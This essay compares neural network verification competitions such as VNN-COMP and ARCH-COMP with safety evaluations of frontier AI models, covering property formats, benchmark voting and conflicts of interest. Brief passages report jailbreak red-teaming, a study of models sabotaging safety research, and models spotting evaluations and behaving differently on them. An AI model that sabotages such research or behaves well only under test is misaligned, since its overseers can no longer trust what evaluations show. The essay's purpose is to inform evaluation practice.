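# Neural network verification competitions and what AI safety evaluations can learn from them

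## What the competitions test and what safety evaluations test

In a neural network verification competition, research groups run their verifiers on the same problems under the same rules. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network has a stated property, or to find an input that violates the property. The property may be that an image classifier gives the same answer when every pixel changes a little, or that the network in an aircraft's collision-avoidance system never ranks a sharp turn as the worst option while another plane is flying straight at the aircraft. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, covers networks on their own. ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly" competition held since 2017, covers physical systems. Since 2019 it has had a category for systems controlled by neural networks, called Artificial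 Intelligence and Neural Network Control Systems (AINNCS).

A safety evaluation tests an AI model for dangerous capabilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. The models tested are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that companies and governments base some of their decisions about releasing these models on such tests. Evaluators have to decide who writes the problems, how to score an answer, how to know whether it is right, and what to do about entrants who prepare for the test. Verification researchers have argued over the same questions since 2017 and have written down their answers.

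### The verification problem

The competitions start with an advantage, which is a question that leaves little room for interpretation. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, set it out as follows. A network N turns an input x, a list of numbers, into an output N(x), another list of numbers. A precondition φ fixes which inputs count, and a postcondition ψ fixes which outputs are acceptable. The verifier must either prove that

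*for every x that satisfies φ, N(x) satisfies ψ*

or supply a counterexample, meaning one concrete x that satisfies φ and whose output violates ψ.

All the difficulty is in "for every". Running the network on a million inputs settles a million cases, and a precondition as modest as "x lies between 0 and 1" already covers infinitely many. A toy network with one input shows how a proof gets around this. Let

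*y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x), for x between 0 and 1,*

where ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise. On this interval neither x nor 1 − x is ever negative, so both ReLUs return their arguments unchanged and y = x + (1 − x) = 1. The network always outputs 1. The property y ≤ 1.5 therefore holds, and that one line of algebra proves it for all inputs at once. The property y ≤ 0.9 fails. One counterexample is x = 0.3, where the two terms are 0.3 and 0.7 and the output is 1, as anyone can check by running the network. (Any other x in the interval would do as well, a luxury that real problems seldom offer.)

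The verdict names confuse newcomers because they come from logic solvers and describe the search for a counterexample. Brix and colleagues ask whether there is an x that satisfies φ while N(x) violates ψ. If there is, the search problem is satisfiable and the verdict is SAT, which means the network violates the property. If there is none, the verdict is UNSAT, which means the property is proved. Checking y ≤ 1.5 therefore gives UNSAT, and checking y ≤ 0.9 gives SAT.

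A verifier may also return "unknown", typically because it has run out of time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance as a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, for example one classifier of handwritten digits with 100 input images. Even a good verifier can run out of time, because neural network verification is NP-complete, as *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) notes, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance.

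A crude verifier can fail even on the toy network. Suppose it bounds the two terms separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier can conclude only that their sum lies between 0 and 2, which doesn't prove that y ≤ 1.5. It can't find a counterexample either, because none exists, so it can only return "unknown".

That program is sound but not complete. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and this program never will, because its limits can be too wide but never too narrow. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every instance. SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered in 2026 as a deliberately minimal baseline, is also incomplete. It searches for a counterexample with a standard attack, computes limits on the outputs if the attack fails, and returns "unknown" if those limits are too wide. Complete tools instead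 split the problem into smaller pieces until they can settle each one.

Unsound tools compete too. SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, samples a network's outputs at many inputs, searches further from the most extreme ones, and reports the property as proved if the worst output it found is acceptable. It would miss a narrow spike between the samples, and such verdicts are "high-confidence but unsound" according to the tool's own description in Ladner and colleagues. Similarly, an attack that finds nothing does not prove that the property holds. Even a method that is sound on paper can be unsound on a computer, because computers round numbers. In their review of the first three competitions, Brix and colleagues judged that few or none of the tools were sound once rounding was taken into account.

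The tools often have to prove local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input do not change the network's answer. For an image x of class t, the precondition allows every image in which no pixel differs from x by more than a small number ε, and the postcondition requires that class t still get the highest score. Local robustness addresses a long-standing concern in machine learning that changes a person can hardly see sometimes make a well-trained classifier give a wrong answer. A proof for one image does not guarantee robustness for another, so these benchmarks contain many images.

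Other properties come from engineering. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft in which a network scores the possible manoeuvres, given the relative position and heading of two planes. One property covers every input where the other plane is straight ahead and approaching, and requires that neither "strong left" nor "strong right" is scored as the worst option. The ACAS Xu networks have only about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, which is still far smaller than a frontier language model.

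### A network alone and a network in control

A network can satisfy every property of this sort and still steer a car into the one in front, because each property concerns a single output, and a crash results from a series of outputs and the physics between them. ARCH-COMP considers the outputs and the physics together.

ARCH-COMP covers hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches. *The ARCH-COMP Friendly Verification Competition for Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, by Abate, Althoff and colleagues, describes a hybrid system as a machine with a finite number of discrete states, each with its own continuous dynamics. In a car with a gearbox controller, for example, the gears are the discrete states, and each gear has its own equation for the car's speed. A guard condition determines when the system may switch states, and a staying condition determines how long it may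 remain in its current state. The switch can happen at any time between when it is allowed and when it is required, so a verifier has to cover every possibility.

Most problems in ARCH-COMP are safety problems, in which the verifier must show that a system starting from any state in a given set never enters a forbidden state. A common method computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach over the next short interval, then repeats the computation from that set. For all but the simplest dynamics, the computed set is larger than the true one. If it grows large enough to touch the forbidden region, the verifier cannot determine whether the system can actually enter that region or the overlap is due only to the overestimate.

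AINNCS puts a neural network in a control loop. In the cruise-control benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe, a network with five layers of 20 neurons takes as input the speeds of two cars and the gap between them, and sets the acceleration of the following car. The gap starts between 79 and 100 metres. The lead car brakes, and for the next five seconds the gap must never fall below 10 metres plus 1.4 times the following car's speed, or about 52 metres at the start. The network acts every tenth of a second, so the verifier has to account for fifty decisions, each of which depends on the effects of the earlier ones.

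Both competitions include aircraft collision avoidance. In VNN-COMP's ACAS Xu problem, tools check whether a single piece of advice is sensible, which researchers call an open-loop problem. AINNCS has a closed-loop problem, VerticalCAS, in which tools check whether the planes ever come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally over a series of advisories. VerticalCAS has nine networks, one for each advisory the pilot may have received a second earlier. The pilot may respond to an advisory with any of several accelerations, and a second later the network for that advisory issues the next one. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, competed in both events in 2026.

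Verifying the closed loop limits the size of the systems that can be checked. According to Abate and colleagues, most AINNCS controllers have had only tens to hundreds of neurons, and the machines they steer have had between two and about ten state variables. The results come closer than VNN-COMP's to what an engineer wants to know, but the systems are much smaller.

### Where the competitions came from

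Neural network verification competitions take the terms SAT and UNSAT from SAT solving. SAT solvers are programs that decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, and their developers held a first competition in 1992 and a regular series from 2002. *The International SAT Solver Competitions* (Järvisalo, Le Berre and colleagues, 2012) credits the series with a significant part in the fast progress that made SAT solving a practical success. This is the organisers' own assessment, but later communities hoped to repeat that success. Software verification followed in 2012 with SV-COMP, a contest for programs that check other programs for errors. It has since become very large, and *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) counts 61 verifiers for C alone and 36,402 tasks for them.

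Researchers on hybrid systems took up the idea more cautiously. In 2017 they added a competition to their yearly workshop, ARCH (Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems). Frehse, Althoff and colleagues (2019), in *ARCH-COMP Statutes*, place the event in the spirit of SV-COMP but rule out any ranking or scoring of tools. They found it hard to define problems and criteria that would fit more than one tool, and they called all reported results "at best rough indicators of performance". The groups for piecewise constant, linear and nonlinear dynamics still declined to rank tools in 2026, according to their abstracts in EasyChair's *ARCH26*. AINNCS, which joined in 2019 with five benchmarks, held its eighth round in 2026 with four tools and twelve benchmarks, also without a ranking.

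VNN-COMP grew directly out of this group. Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University, a co-author of the ARCH-COMP statutes, and Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon University sent out the invitation in February 2020. *VNN-COMP 2020 Call for Participation* (Johnson, 2020) names ARCH-COMP and SV-COMP as the models and describes a friendly event with no rankings, "given the infancy of the area". The host workshop moved online from Los Angeles, and its page (VNN20, 2020) lists the discussion of the competition for 21 July. Eight teams took part, on five benchmarks. From 2021 there were scores and a winner. The seventh edition, whose results the organisers presented in Lisbon on 24 July 2026, had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances in total.

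Brix and colleagues list four aims for VNN-COMP:

- Standards: every tool should read networks and properties in the same file format, so that a practitioner can try several tools without rewriting the problem for each.
- Comparison: dozens of papers on verification appear every year, many with benchmarks of their own, and authors may spend more time tuning their own method than the methods they compare it with. A competition puts all the tools on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost.
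- Direction: a benchmark in the competition attracts work on the problem behind it. The largest network grew from 855,600 parameters in 2020 to 138 million in 2022.
- Community: entrants argue over rules and benchmarks beforehand and meet at a workshop afterwards, and the yearly report gives newcomers a summary of current methods.

SV-COMP lists more aims, including training doctoral students and giving computing time to teams that cannot afford it. The first aim in ARCH-COMP's statutes is observation, which means providing a forum for learning which methods suit which problems. None of these events is meant to certify a network as safe. A proof in VNN-COMP may well be useful to the network's owner, but the organisers do not run the competition for that purpose.

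### The kinds of safety evaluation

Safety evaluations of AI models do serve a judgement about the model, and they differ by the question behind them.

A dangerous capability evaluation measures what a model can do for somebody who is trying to get the most out of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the capabilities that matter, including cyberattacks, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, psychological manipulation, deception, and AI research itself. The result depends on elicitation, which is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. In verification terms, this is a question of existence, so one success is enough to show that the model has the capability, but even a hundred failures may only mean that the evaluators didn't try hard enough.

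A behaviour evaluation measures what a model tends to do, also called its propensities. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, placed models in simulated scenarios as research assistants inside an AI company and observed whether they sabotaged safety research. A model capable of sabotage may never attempt it, or may attempt it once in ten thousand tasks, so a behaviour evaluation often has to estimate a rate. A single counterexample therefore settles much less than it does in VNN-COMP.

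*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tries to forecast, before release, the rate at which a model will misbehave with real users. The hardest cases are those in which the model uses tools, since a faithful simulation may have to recreate files, accounts or other things that the model's actions change. This is the same closed-loop problem as in AINNCS, except that there are no equations for the world outside the model.

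A safeguard evaluation tests whether the protections around a model hold under attack. The usual method is red-teaming, in which people or automated systems act as attackers and search, for example, for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safety restrictions. Some red-teaming is done in competitions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a large one that found over 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems in production. Each exploit is a counterexample in the verifier's sense, a concrete input that others can retry, although a model that picks its words partly at random may not fail the same way twice.

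Safety evaluations lack an UNSAT verdict. According to the Singapore document, the worst behaviour that evaluators find is only a lower bound on the worst that a model could do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that when red teams find no risks, this does not mean that the risks are low. A clean result is closer to "unknown" than to a proof. Better tools alone would not close the gap, because nobody has written down a precondition and a postcondition for "gives no useful help to a person building a weapon". In an image verification problem, each pixel can change by at most ε, but no such number defines the range of requests that a chatbot may receive.

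In 2026, AI companies test their own models and run internal red teams, and government institutes such as the UK's do their own studies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies also rely increasingly on external evaluators to test for dangerous capabilities before release, and that these evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. VNN-COMP entrants, by contrast, can download every network in the contest.

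### Who gets the score

VNN-COMP scores the verification tools. Every entrant gets the same networks, and a tool earns ten points for either a valid counterexample or a correct proof. A safety evaluation instead scores the model, and usually doesn't score the testing method, which is the counterpart of the verifier. This makes a good result hard to interpret, because a short list of successful attacks could come from a strong safeguard or a weak red team. The forecasting approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* is a partial remedy. A developer who states an expected rate of misbehaviour before release can later compare it with what users encountered, and so check whether the evaluation was right.

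A model that can tell a test from real use could also behave well during a safety evaluation and differently elsewhere, because evaluators can only sample its behaviour. A network in VNN-COMP has no such opportunity, since a sound verifier covers every input that the precondition allows and a single bad one rules out a proof. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models as increasingly likely to identify certain tasks as evaluations and to act differently on them. The UK AI Security Institute therefore tested whether models could tell evaluations from real use, alongside its tests for sabotage. When its researchers asked models to sort records of evaluation runs on ordinary coding tasks from records of real use, the models did little better than chance.

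## Stating the problem in a common format

Since its second edition in 2021, VNN-COMP has given every tool the same two files and time limit for each instance. One file contains the network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), an open-source format that lets developers train a network in one software library and run it in another. The other contains the property in VNN-LIB, a small language based on SMT-LIB, the standard input language of general-purpose logic solvers.

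An ONNX file lists the operations a network performs and the numbers they use. The toy network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) needs three operations. The first turns x into the pair x and 1 − x, the second applies ReLU to each, and the third adds the results. In *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) set out version 1.0 of VNN-LIB. They allowed only 21 ONNX operators, partly because they wanted operations whose meaning was well understood.

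### A file that describes a failure

A VNN-LIB file describes the counterexample that the verifier should look for. Take the property that y ≤ 1.5 for every x between 0 and 1. A counterexample would be an x between 0 and 1 for which y is above 1.5, and in version 1.0 those conditions take three lines:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (> Y_0 1.5))
```

The comparison sign comes before the two things it compares. Counting starts at zero, so `X_0` is the network's first input and `Y_0` is its first output. The verifier reads these lines together with the ONNX file and searches for an x that meets all three conditions. No such x exists, so the verifier returns UNSAT. It would return SAT if the 1.5 were replaced with 0.9.

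The author of the file has to turn the property into its opposite by hand, and small slips matter. Suppose the property is y ≤ 1 for the same range of x. It is true, because the toy network outputs exactly 1 throughout that range. But if the author types `>=` instead of `>`, every x in the range counts as a counterexample and a true property comes out as violated. (Agate, one of the 2026 entrants, could not read strict inequalities at all when its developer submitted it, according to the tool descriptions in Ladner and colleagues.)

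For local robustness, a counterexample is a slightly changed image for which any wrong class scores higher than the right one, so the file must list each wrong class as an alternative. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) shows part of such a file for a classifier with 792 inputs and ten classes. The definition of robustness takes one line of mathematics, but the file runs to a couple of thousand lines. Version 1.0 of the format has no way to refer to a whole image at once, so each of the 792 inputs needs its own lower and upper bound.

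### What version 1.0 left open

VNN-LIB 1.0 was easy for machines to read, which helped it spread, but it had no formal grammar. Every team wrote its own parser, and Ladner and colleagues report that the tools ended up accepting slightly different languages.

The 2023 description shows how this could happen. An entry in a table of inputs can be named either by row and column, as in `X_0-1`, or by a single running number. The numbering goes row by row according to the text, but column by column according to the formula beneath it. In a table with two rows and three columns, the second entry of the first row is therefore `X_1` by the text and `X_2` by the formula.

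Worse, the same description uses the output conditions to define safe outputs, whereas the competition uses them to define unsafe ones. Its example is a cruise controller whose acceleration must stay between −3 and 1. A competition tool given those bounds would search for an acceleration within them, find one, and report a correct controller as faulty.

Version 1.0 also assumed one network with one input and one output, so it couldn't directly express some natural properties. Monotonicity, for example, means that a larger input never gives a smaller output, so checking it requires comparing the same network's outputs on two inputs. Engineers who have compressed a network may also want to check that the smaller version agrees with the original. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual workaround, which was to merge the networks into one ONNX file beforehand. Verifiers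 then couldn't reuse results about one copy when analysing the other, and the file they checked was not the one anyone would deploy.

Several VNN-COMP benchmarks contain such workarounds. In LinearizeNN, the property compares the output of an aircraft-taxiing controller with a simple formula of its inputs. VNN-LIB 1.0 could not relate outputs to inputs, so the proposers added a connection that carries the inputs through to the output, followed by a layer that computes the formula. In ml4acopf, a network predicts power flows in an electricity grid, and the property involves sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB lacks, so the proposers built the whole calculation of the violations into the network. In both cases, part of the property is now inside the network being verified, and a mistake in that part would look like a fault in the original network or hide a real one.

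### Version 2.0

In July 2025, Matthew Daggitt of the University of Western Australia told the competition's mailing list that two master's students he supervised, Ann Roy and Allen Antony, were drafting a new version of the VNN-LIB standard with the original Italian team (Daggitt, *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard*, 2025). He hoped to have it ready for VNN-COMP 2026, and he announced the finished standard on 14 December 2025 (Daggitt, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, 2025).

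After an opening line with the version number, the toy problem now looks like this:

```
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.5))
```

The declaration gives each input and output a name, a number type and a shape, here a single number. A file can declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can put conditions on values inside a network. For monotonicity, the author declares the network twice, marks the second as `equal-to` the first, and describes two inputs whose outputs are in the wrong order. This mark lets the verifier reuse its results.

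Roy and colleagues included the word `real` because many verifiers ignore rounding and they didn't want to exclude those tools. Writing `real` explicitly permits the verifier to ignore rounding, while writing `float32` does not.

The new standard also defines the exact mathematical question that a file expresses. This is difficult because, unlike an SMT-LIB file, which contains its whole problem, a VNN-LIB file depends on a network stored elsewhere in ONNX, a format with no formal definition. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX's documentation explains convolution, the basic operation of image networks, in one sentence without a formula. Version 2.0 therefore lists exactly what a definition of ONNX would have to supply and defines everything else in terms of that list. Roy and colleagues wrote out the result in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that it is consistent. ONNX itself still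 has no formal definition, though a working group has been trying to define a safety-related part of it since 2024 and has announced no release date.

For tool developers, the practical additions probably matter more. The release came with shared parsers, which Daggitt found to be 2 to 1,000 times as fast as those in some existing tools. The VNN-LIB project's Python parser can also convert files from the new format to the one earlier competitions used. There is a standard command for starting a verifier and another for listing the features it supports. The VNN-LIB project collects those lists in a public database.

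Version 2.0 came into use quickly. In VNN-COMP 2026, seven months after its release, all 24 benchmarks in the regular track had a 2.0 version. The extended track holds the benchmarks that fewer than half of the entrants voted for, and four of its six came only in 2.0, including a monotonicity benchmark on the ACAS Xu networks and one on a network with several kinds of input. Most tools handled the change by using the 1.0 file when they did not recognise something in the 2.0 file. The organisers intend to drop version 1.0 next year.

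That is fast for a standard, but it is better evidence of willingness to adopt the new language than of its use for new questions. Every regular benchmark also had a 1.0 version, so none of them strictly needed the new language. The four benchmarks that did need it account for 200 of the competition's 3,618 instances.

### From the road to the network

The deeper objection in Cordeiro and colleagues is that a better language doesn't help an engineer who has no network property to write down. The objection comes from inside the field, since Daggitt is a co-author and four other co-authors helped write the 2026 competition report. Engineers care about what a whole system does, but the network is one component, and its inputs and outputs are lists of numbers. Somebody has to work out which property of those numbers would make the system safe.

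*Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* (Daggitt, 2026) gives an example of how much work it can take to state a problem in a common format. A car drives along a road in a crosswind and must stay on the road, within 3 units of the centre line, however long it drives. At each step the wind can change by at most 1 unit, and the position sensor can be wrong by at most 0.25. A neural network receives the current sensor reading x and the previous reading y, and outputs a change in sideways velocity.

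"Never leaves the road" is not a property of the network, which knows nothing of roads or wind. Daggitt's replacement is

*|N(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever x and y are both between −3.25 and 3.25.*

In other words, the network must stay within 1.25 of the simple rule y − 2x. Under that rule the car's old position, speed and wind cancel out of the equation for its next position, and only the errors remain. The wind contributes at most 1. The current sensor error counts twice and the previous one once, which makes at most 0.75. The network's departure from the rule adds less than 1.25. The total is less than 3, so the car is still on the road, and the same argument applies at the next step. (The readings can reach 3.25 because the car may be at 3 with a sensor error of 0.25.)

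A verifier can check this property only after more translation. The network takes readings rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the absolute value has to be split into two searches. One of them looks for inputs with 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75. Someone reading that line in a benchmark file could not tell that it concerns a car in the wind, and Daggitt remarks that nobody wants to write such files by hand. Daggitt and others have developed a language called Vehicle, in which the engineer states the property in terms of the original problem and a compiler produces the VNN-LIB files. Vehicle automates the rescaling and splitting, but a person still has to find the rule y − 2x using equations for the car.

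Requirements for perception are harder to state because there are no equations to start from. The natural requirement for an image classifier is that it correctly classifies every image it receives in use, but nobody can define that set of images. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the usual substitute for the set, a small region around each known example. Local robustness dominates the benchmarks partly because it can be stated formally when the natural requirement can't.

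A related problem has been called the "embedding gap". Suppose an input means either "no" or "yes", encoded as 0 and 1. A file can allow just those two values, but a verifier then has to treat them as separate cases, and with many such inputs the cases multiply. So the file usually allows everything from 0 to 1 instead. The verifier must then also prove the property for values like 0.97, which mean nothing, and it may reject a good network because of an input that can never occur.

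### Running a test and defining harm

Safety evaluations of language models have instead standardised how tests are run. Inspect, an open-source framework that the UK AI Security Institute released in 2024, gives evaluators a common way to build and run tests. A test in Inspect consists of a dataset of prompts, a "solver" that gets the model to respond (perhaps over many steps and with tools), and a "scorer" that grades the result. Another team can run the same code on a different model. Inspect standardises far more of how a test is run than VNN-LIB's command line does.

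The scorer determines what counts as harmful or deceptive, and it can be any program. For a multiple-choice chemistry question, it compares letters, while for an open-ended answer it is often another language model with written grading instructions. Two teams can therefore both use Inspect and publish a rate of "deceptive" answers but measure different things, if one counts only false statements and the other also counts misleading omissions. In VNN-COMP, the property file would show this difference, and any tool could check either version.

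Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is named after. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine this in 445 language model benchmarks published at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. About half were meant to measure concepts, such as reasoning or harmlessness, whose definitions were vague or disputed. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. The first of the review's eight recommendations is to define what is being measured.

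The review covers published academic benchmarks, so its percentages may not hold for the tests that AI companies and government institutes run before a release. But those evaluators use similar terms, and I wouldn't expect "deceptive" to be easier to define than "reasoning", given that verification researchers struggled to define a correct image.

### A chatbot question as a box

One VNN-COMP benchmark, safeNLP, is an attempt to state a question about chatbot behaviour formally. It comes from two concerns. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks, and medical chatbots can do harm if they fail to notice that a question is medical. safeNLP is part of the regular track in 2026 and has the most instances of any benchmark, at 1,080.

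Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) explain the method behind it in *NLP Verification*. They start from a sentence such as "Are you a robot?" and produce variants with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing written with a language model. Another model, Sentence-BERT, turns each variant into a list of numbers, which is a point in a 30-dimensional space. The precondition is the smallest box containing all the points. The property is that a small classifier with about 4,000 parameters labels every point in the box as a question about being a robot.

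The proof covers only the small classifier, not Sentence-BERT or the chatbot's reply. The law is about the reply, and a chatbot could recognise the question every time and still answer it falsely.

The box also represents "all the ways of asking this" poorly. Nearly all of its points correspond to no sentence, so a proof can be correct and cover almost nothing that a user might type. Casadio and colleagues measured this coverage by generating new variants of the sentences and counting how many fell inside the boxes. The table gives their results for a classifier without special training, which they tried to verify with ERAN, an incomplete verifier.

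| Box around each sentence | Robot questions: boxes proved | Robot questions: new variants inside | Medical questions: boxes proved | Medical questions: new variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube with sides of 0.01 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube with sides of 0.1 | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box fitted to variants of the sentence | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The verifier proves nearly everything with the smallest cubes, but for the medical questions those cubes contain only 10 of 11,209 new variants. Casadio and colleagues call such results "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". Cubes with sides ten times as long capture many more sentences, but in 30 dimensions their volume is 10³⁰ times as large, and the proofs mostly fail. The fitted boxes, which safeNLP uses, do better on both capture and proof for the medical questions. For the robot questions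 they capture almost half of the variants, yet ERAN proves fewer than 2% of them. Marabou, a complete verifier, proves 11.69%. The networks in safeNLP were given extra training to make proofs easier.

Even the 47.67% figure overstates how well the method would work in practice. The new variants of the robot questions were misspellings and small edits to words, like "Are you a ronot?", and the boxes had been shaped using the same kind of edits. People who want to know whether they are talking to a machine will often use quite different words.

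A variant also doesn't always keep the original meaning. When the researchers had a language model rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about being human. If its point ends up in the box, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it. The hard part of the definition, deciding which sentences mean the same thing, is therefore left to a language model, much as it is when a model grades answers in Inspect. Casadio and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the share of new sentences inside the boxes alongside the share of boxes proved. VNN-COMP awards points only for proofs and counterexamples.

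## Who supplies the benchmarks and what happens when they become easy

safeNLP is in VNN-COMP because Marco Casadio and three colleagues offered it, and it counts towards the main ranking because at least half of the 2026 entrants voted for it. No committee decides which problems neural network verification ought to solve. Researchers and companies propose them, and the teams that will compete on them choose.

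### From proposal to ballot

In 2021 each team could propose one benchmark. In 2022 a team could submit or endorse two, and according to Brix and colleagues the endorsements let companies contribute a problem without entering a tool. Collins Aerospace contributed a benchmark that year in which networks estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. The company wanted closer contact between verification researchers and the aerospace industry, and its benchmark is still in use.

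In 2026 the organisers called for participation in February, took proposals from April to June and collected the finished tools by mid-July. The benchmarks were discussed in a public GitHub thread. Brix and colleagues warn that proposers should expect requests for changes at this stage, because tool developers are trying to support the new problem.

Many proposers simplify their problem without being asked, so a benchmark with an industrial name can differ from the system used in industry. NN4Sys includes networks that predict where a database keeps a record. The original design is a tree of small networks, in which the first network's output determines which one runs next. Verifiers handle that switch poorly, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace the tree. The YOLO benchmark, which covers object detection, replaces the main part of a well-known detector with a much smaller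 network.

The rules also cap running time. The time limits of all instances in a benchmark may add up to six hours at most, which a proposer can spend on six instances of an hour each or on 100 instances of 3.6 minutes. Somebody has to pay for the computing, so some cap is unavoidable, but it helps to determine how hard a problem is. The 186 ACAS Xu instances originally took between seconds and days each, and some never finished. Under the cap they get 116 seconds each. Those in safeNLP get 20 seconds each. (The cap isn't rigid. Two regular benchmarks had 15 and 11.5 hours in 2026.)

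Voting on benchmarks was introduced last, as *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* describes (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024). A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the entrants vote for it. A single vote is enough for the extended track, which is ranked separately. A benchmark with no votes would go unscored, but that has not happened yet. The regular track had 12 benchmarks in 2024, 16 in 2025 according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and 24 in 2026.

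### Entrants who choose their own problems

Entrants supplied at least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, which is an obvious conflict of interest. Seven came from the developers of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won, and three from Stanley Bak's group at Stony Brook University, which entered the runner-up, Vibecheck. The developers of CORA, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple contributed one each. Six of the competition report's nine authors also worked on a tool that competed.

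A team that proposes a benchmark can gain an advantage without cheating, because it proposes the kind of network it has been working on, and its tool will naturally be good at that kind.

Ladner and colleagues publish the full scores for each benchmark, which allow a rough check of whether α,β-CROWN won because of the seven benchmarks its own team proposed. A tool can earn up to 100 points per benchmark. α,β-CROWN earned 643.9 points on those seven, and Vibecheck earned 646.1. α,β-CROWN's whole winning margin of 65 points came from the other 17 benchmarks, so its own proposals did not decide first place.

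The comparison with third-placed PyRAT is less reassuring, because PyRAT averaged 84 points on the other 17 benchmarks but only 54 on the seven from the α,β-CROWN team. That team may propose harder problems. But Vibecheck, the only tool that kept up with α,β-CROWN, uses some of the same techniques, so the seven benchmarks may favour a family of methods rather than a single tool.

Several safeguards limit how much teams can benefit from proposing their own benchmarks. One team cannot vote a benchmark into the regular track alone. Every benchmark carries the same weight, so a team gains nothing by adding more instances to its own. Outsiders also propose benchmarks, including power-grid researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos. Proposers may also have to supply fresh random instances for the final run. Because all the files are public, anyone can recompute the ranking without a particular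 team's benchmarks.

The vote introduces its own bias, because a team has little reason to support a benchmark that its tool cannot read. The four benchmarks that existed only in VNN-LIB 2.0 all went into the extended track, where just six of the 13 tools scored. But teams don't vote only in their own interest, since they also put a traffic-sign benchmark into the regular track, and ten of the 13 tools scored nothing on it.

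Arguably, a bigger weakness is that only tool developers vote on which proposed problems count. Collins Aerospace can propose a problem but can't vote on it. An aircraft certification authority can't vote either, though it might care more about one monotonicity proof than about proofs that the classifications of a hundred images are robust.

### A forum instead of a ballot

In AINNCS, the ARCH-COMP category for neural network controllers, participants choose the benchmarks by consensus rather than by vote, in an online forum that anyone can join. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that reaching a consensus took compromises and that the chosen benchmarks may suit some tools better than others. This is easier to accept because AINNCS does not rank the tools.

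VerticalCAS, the aircraft problem with nine networks, is an example of such a compromise. Some tools can't efficiently track every acceleration the pilot might choose, so the benchmark allows two easier versions. The pilot always picks the middle acceleration in one version, and the acceleration that takes the aircraft closer to the intruder in the other. All three tools that reported results on VerticalCAS in 2026 used the easier versions.

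AINNCS also kept the same 12 benchmarks in 2025 and 2026, because several were still open and a fixed set makes the two years comparable. The four tools settled essentially the same instances in both years, but JuliaReach became much faster. It proved one property of a double pendulum in 14 minutes instead of 40.

Two benchmarks show why the organisers were in no hurry to replace the set. In CartPole, a network balances a pole on a cart, acting every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 times. CORA could prove the property only after shrinking the range of starting states to 40% in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of the original volume. In the spacecraft docking problem, the speed limit is a nonlinear function of the distance to the other craft, and no tool has solved the problem as stated. JuliaReach solved a version with half the range of starting velocities.

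### Neither all solved nor all unsolved

Brix and colleagues advise people proposing VNN-COMP benchmarks to avoid tasks where no tool solves anything or every tool solves everything, since neither kind reveals a difference between tools. A benchmark that starts between those extremes can later become too easy. The organisers kept cifar2020, an image benchmark from the first competition, as an unscored extra in 2021 and 2022. By then so few unsolved instances remained that even a much better verifier could have improved the result only slightly.

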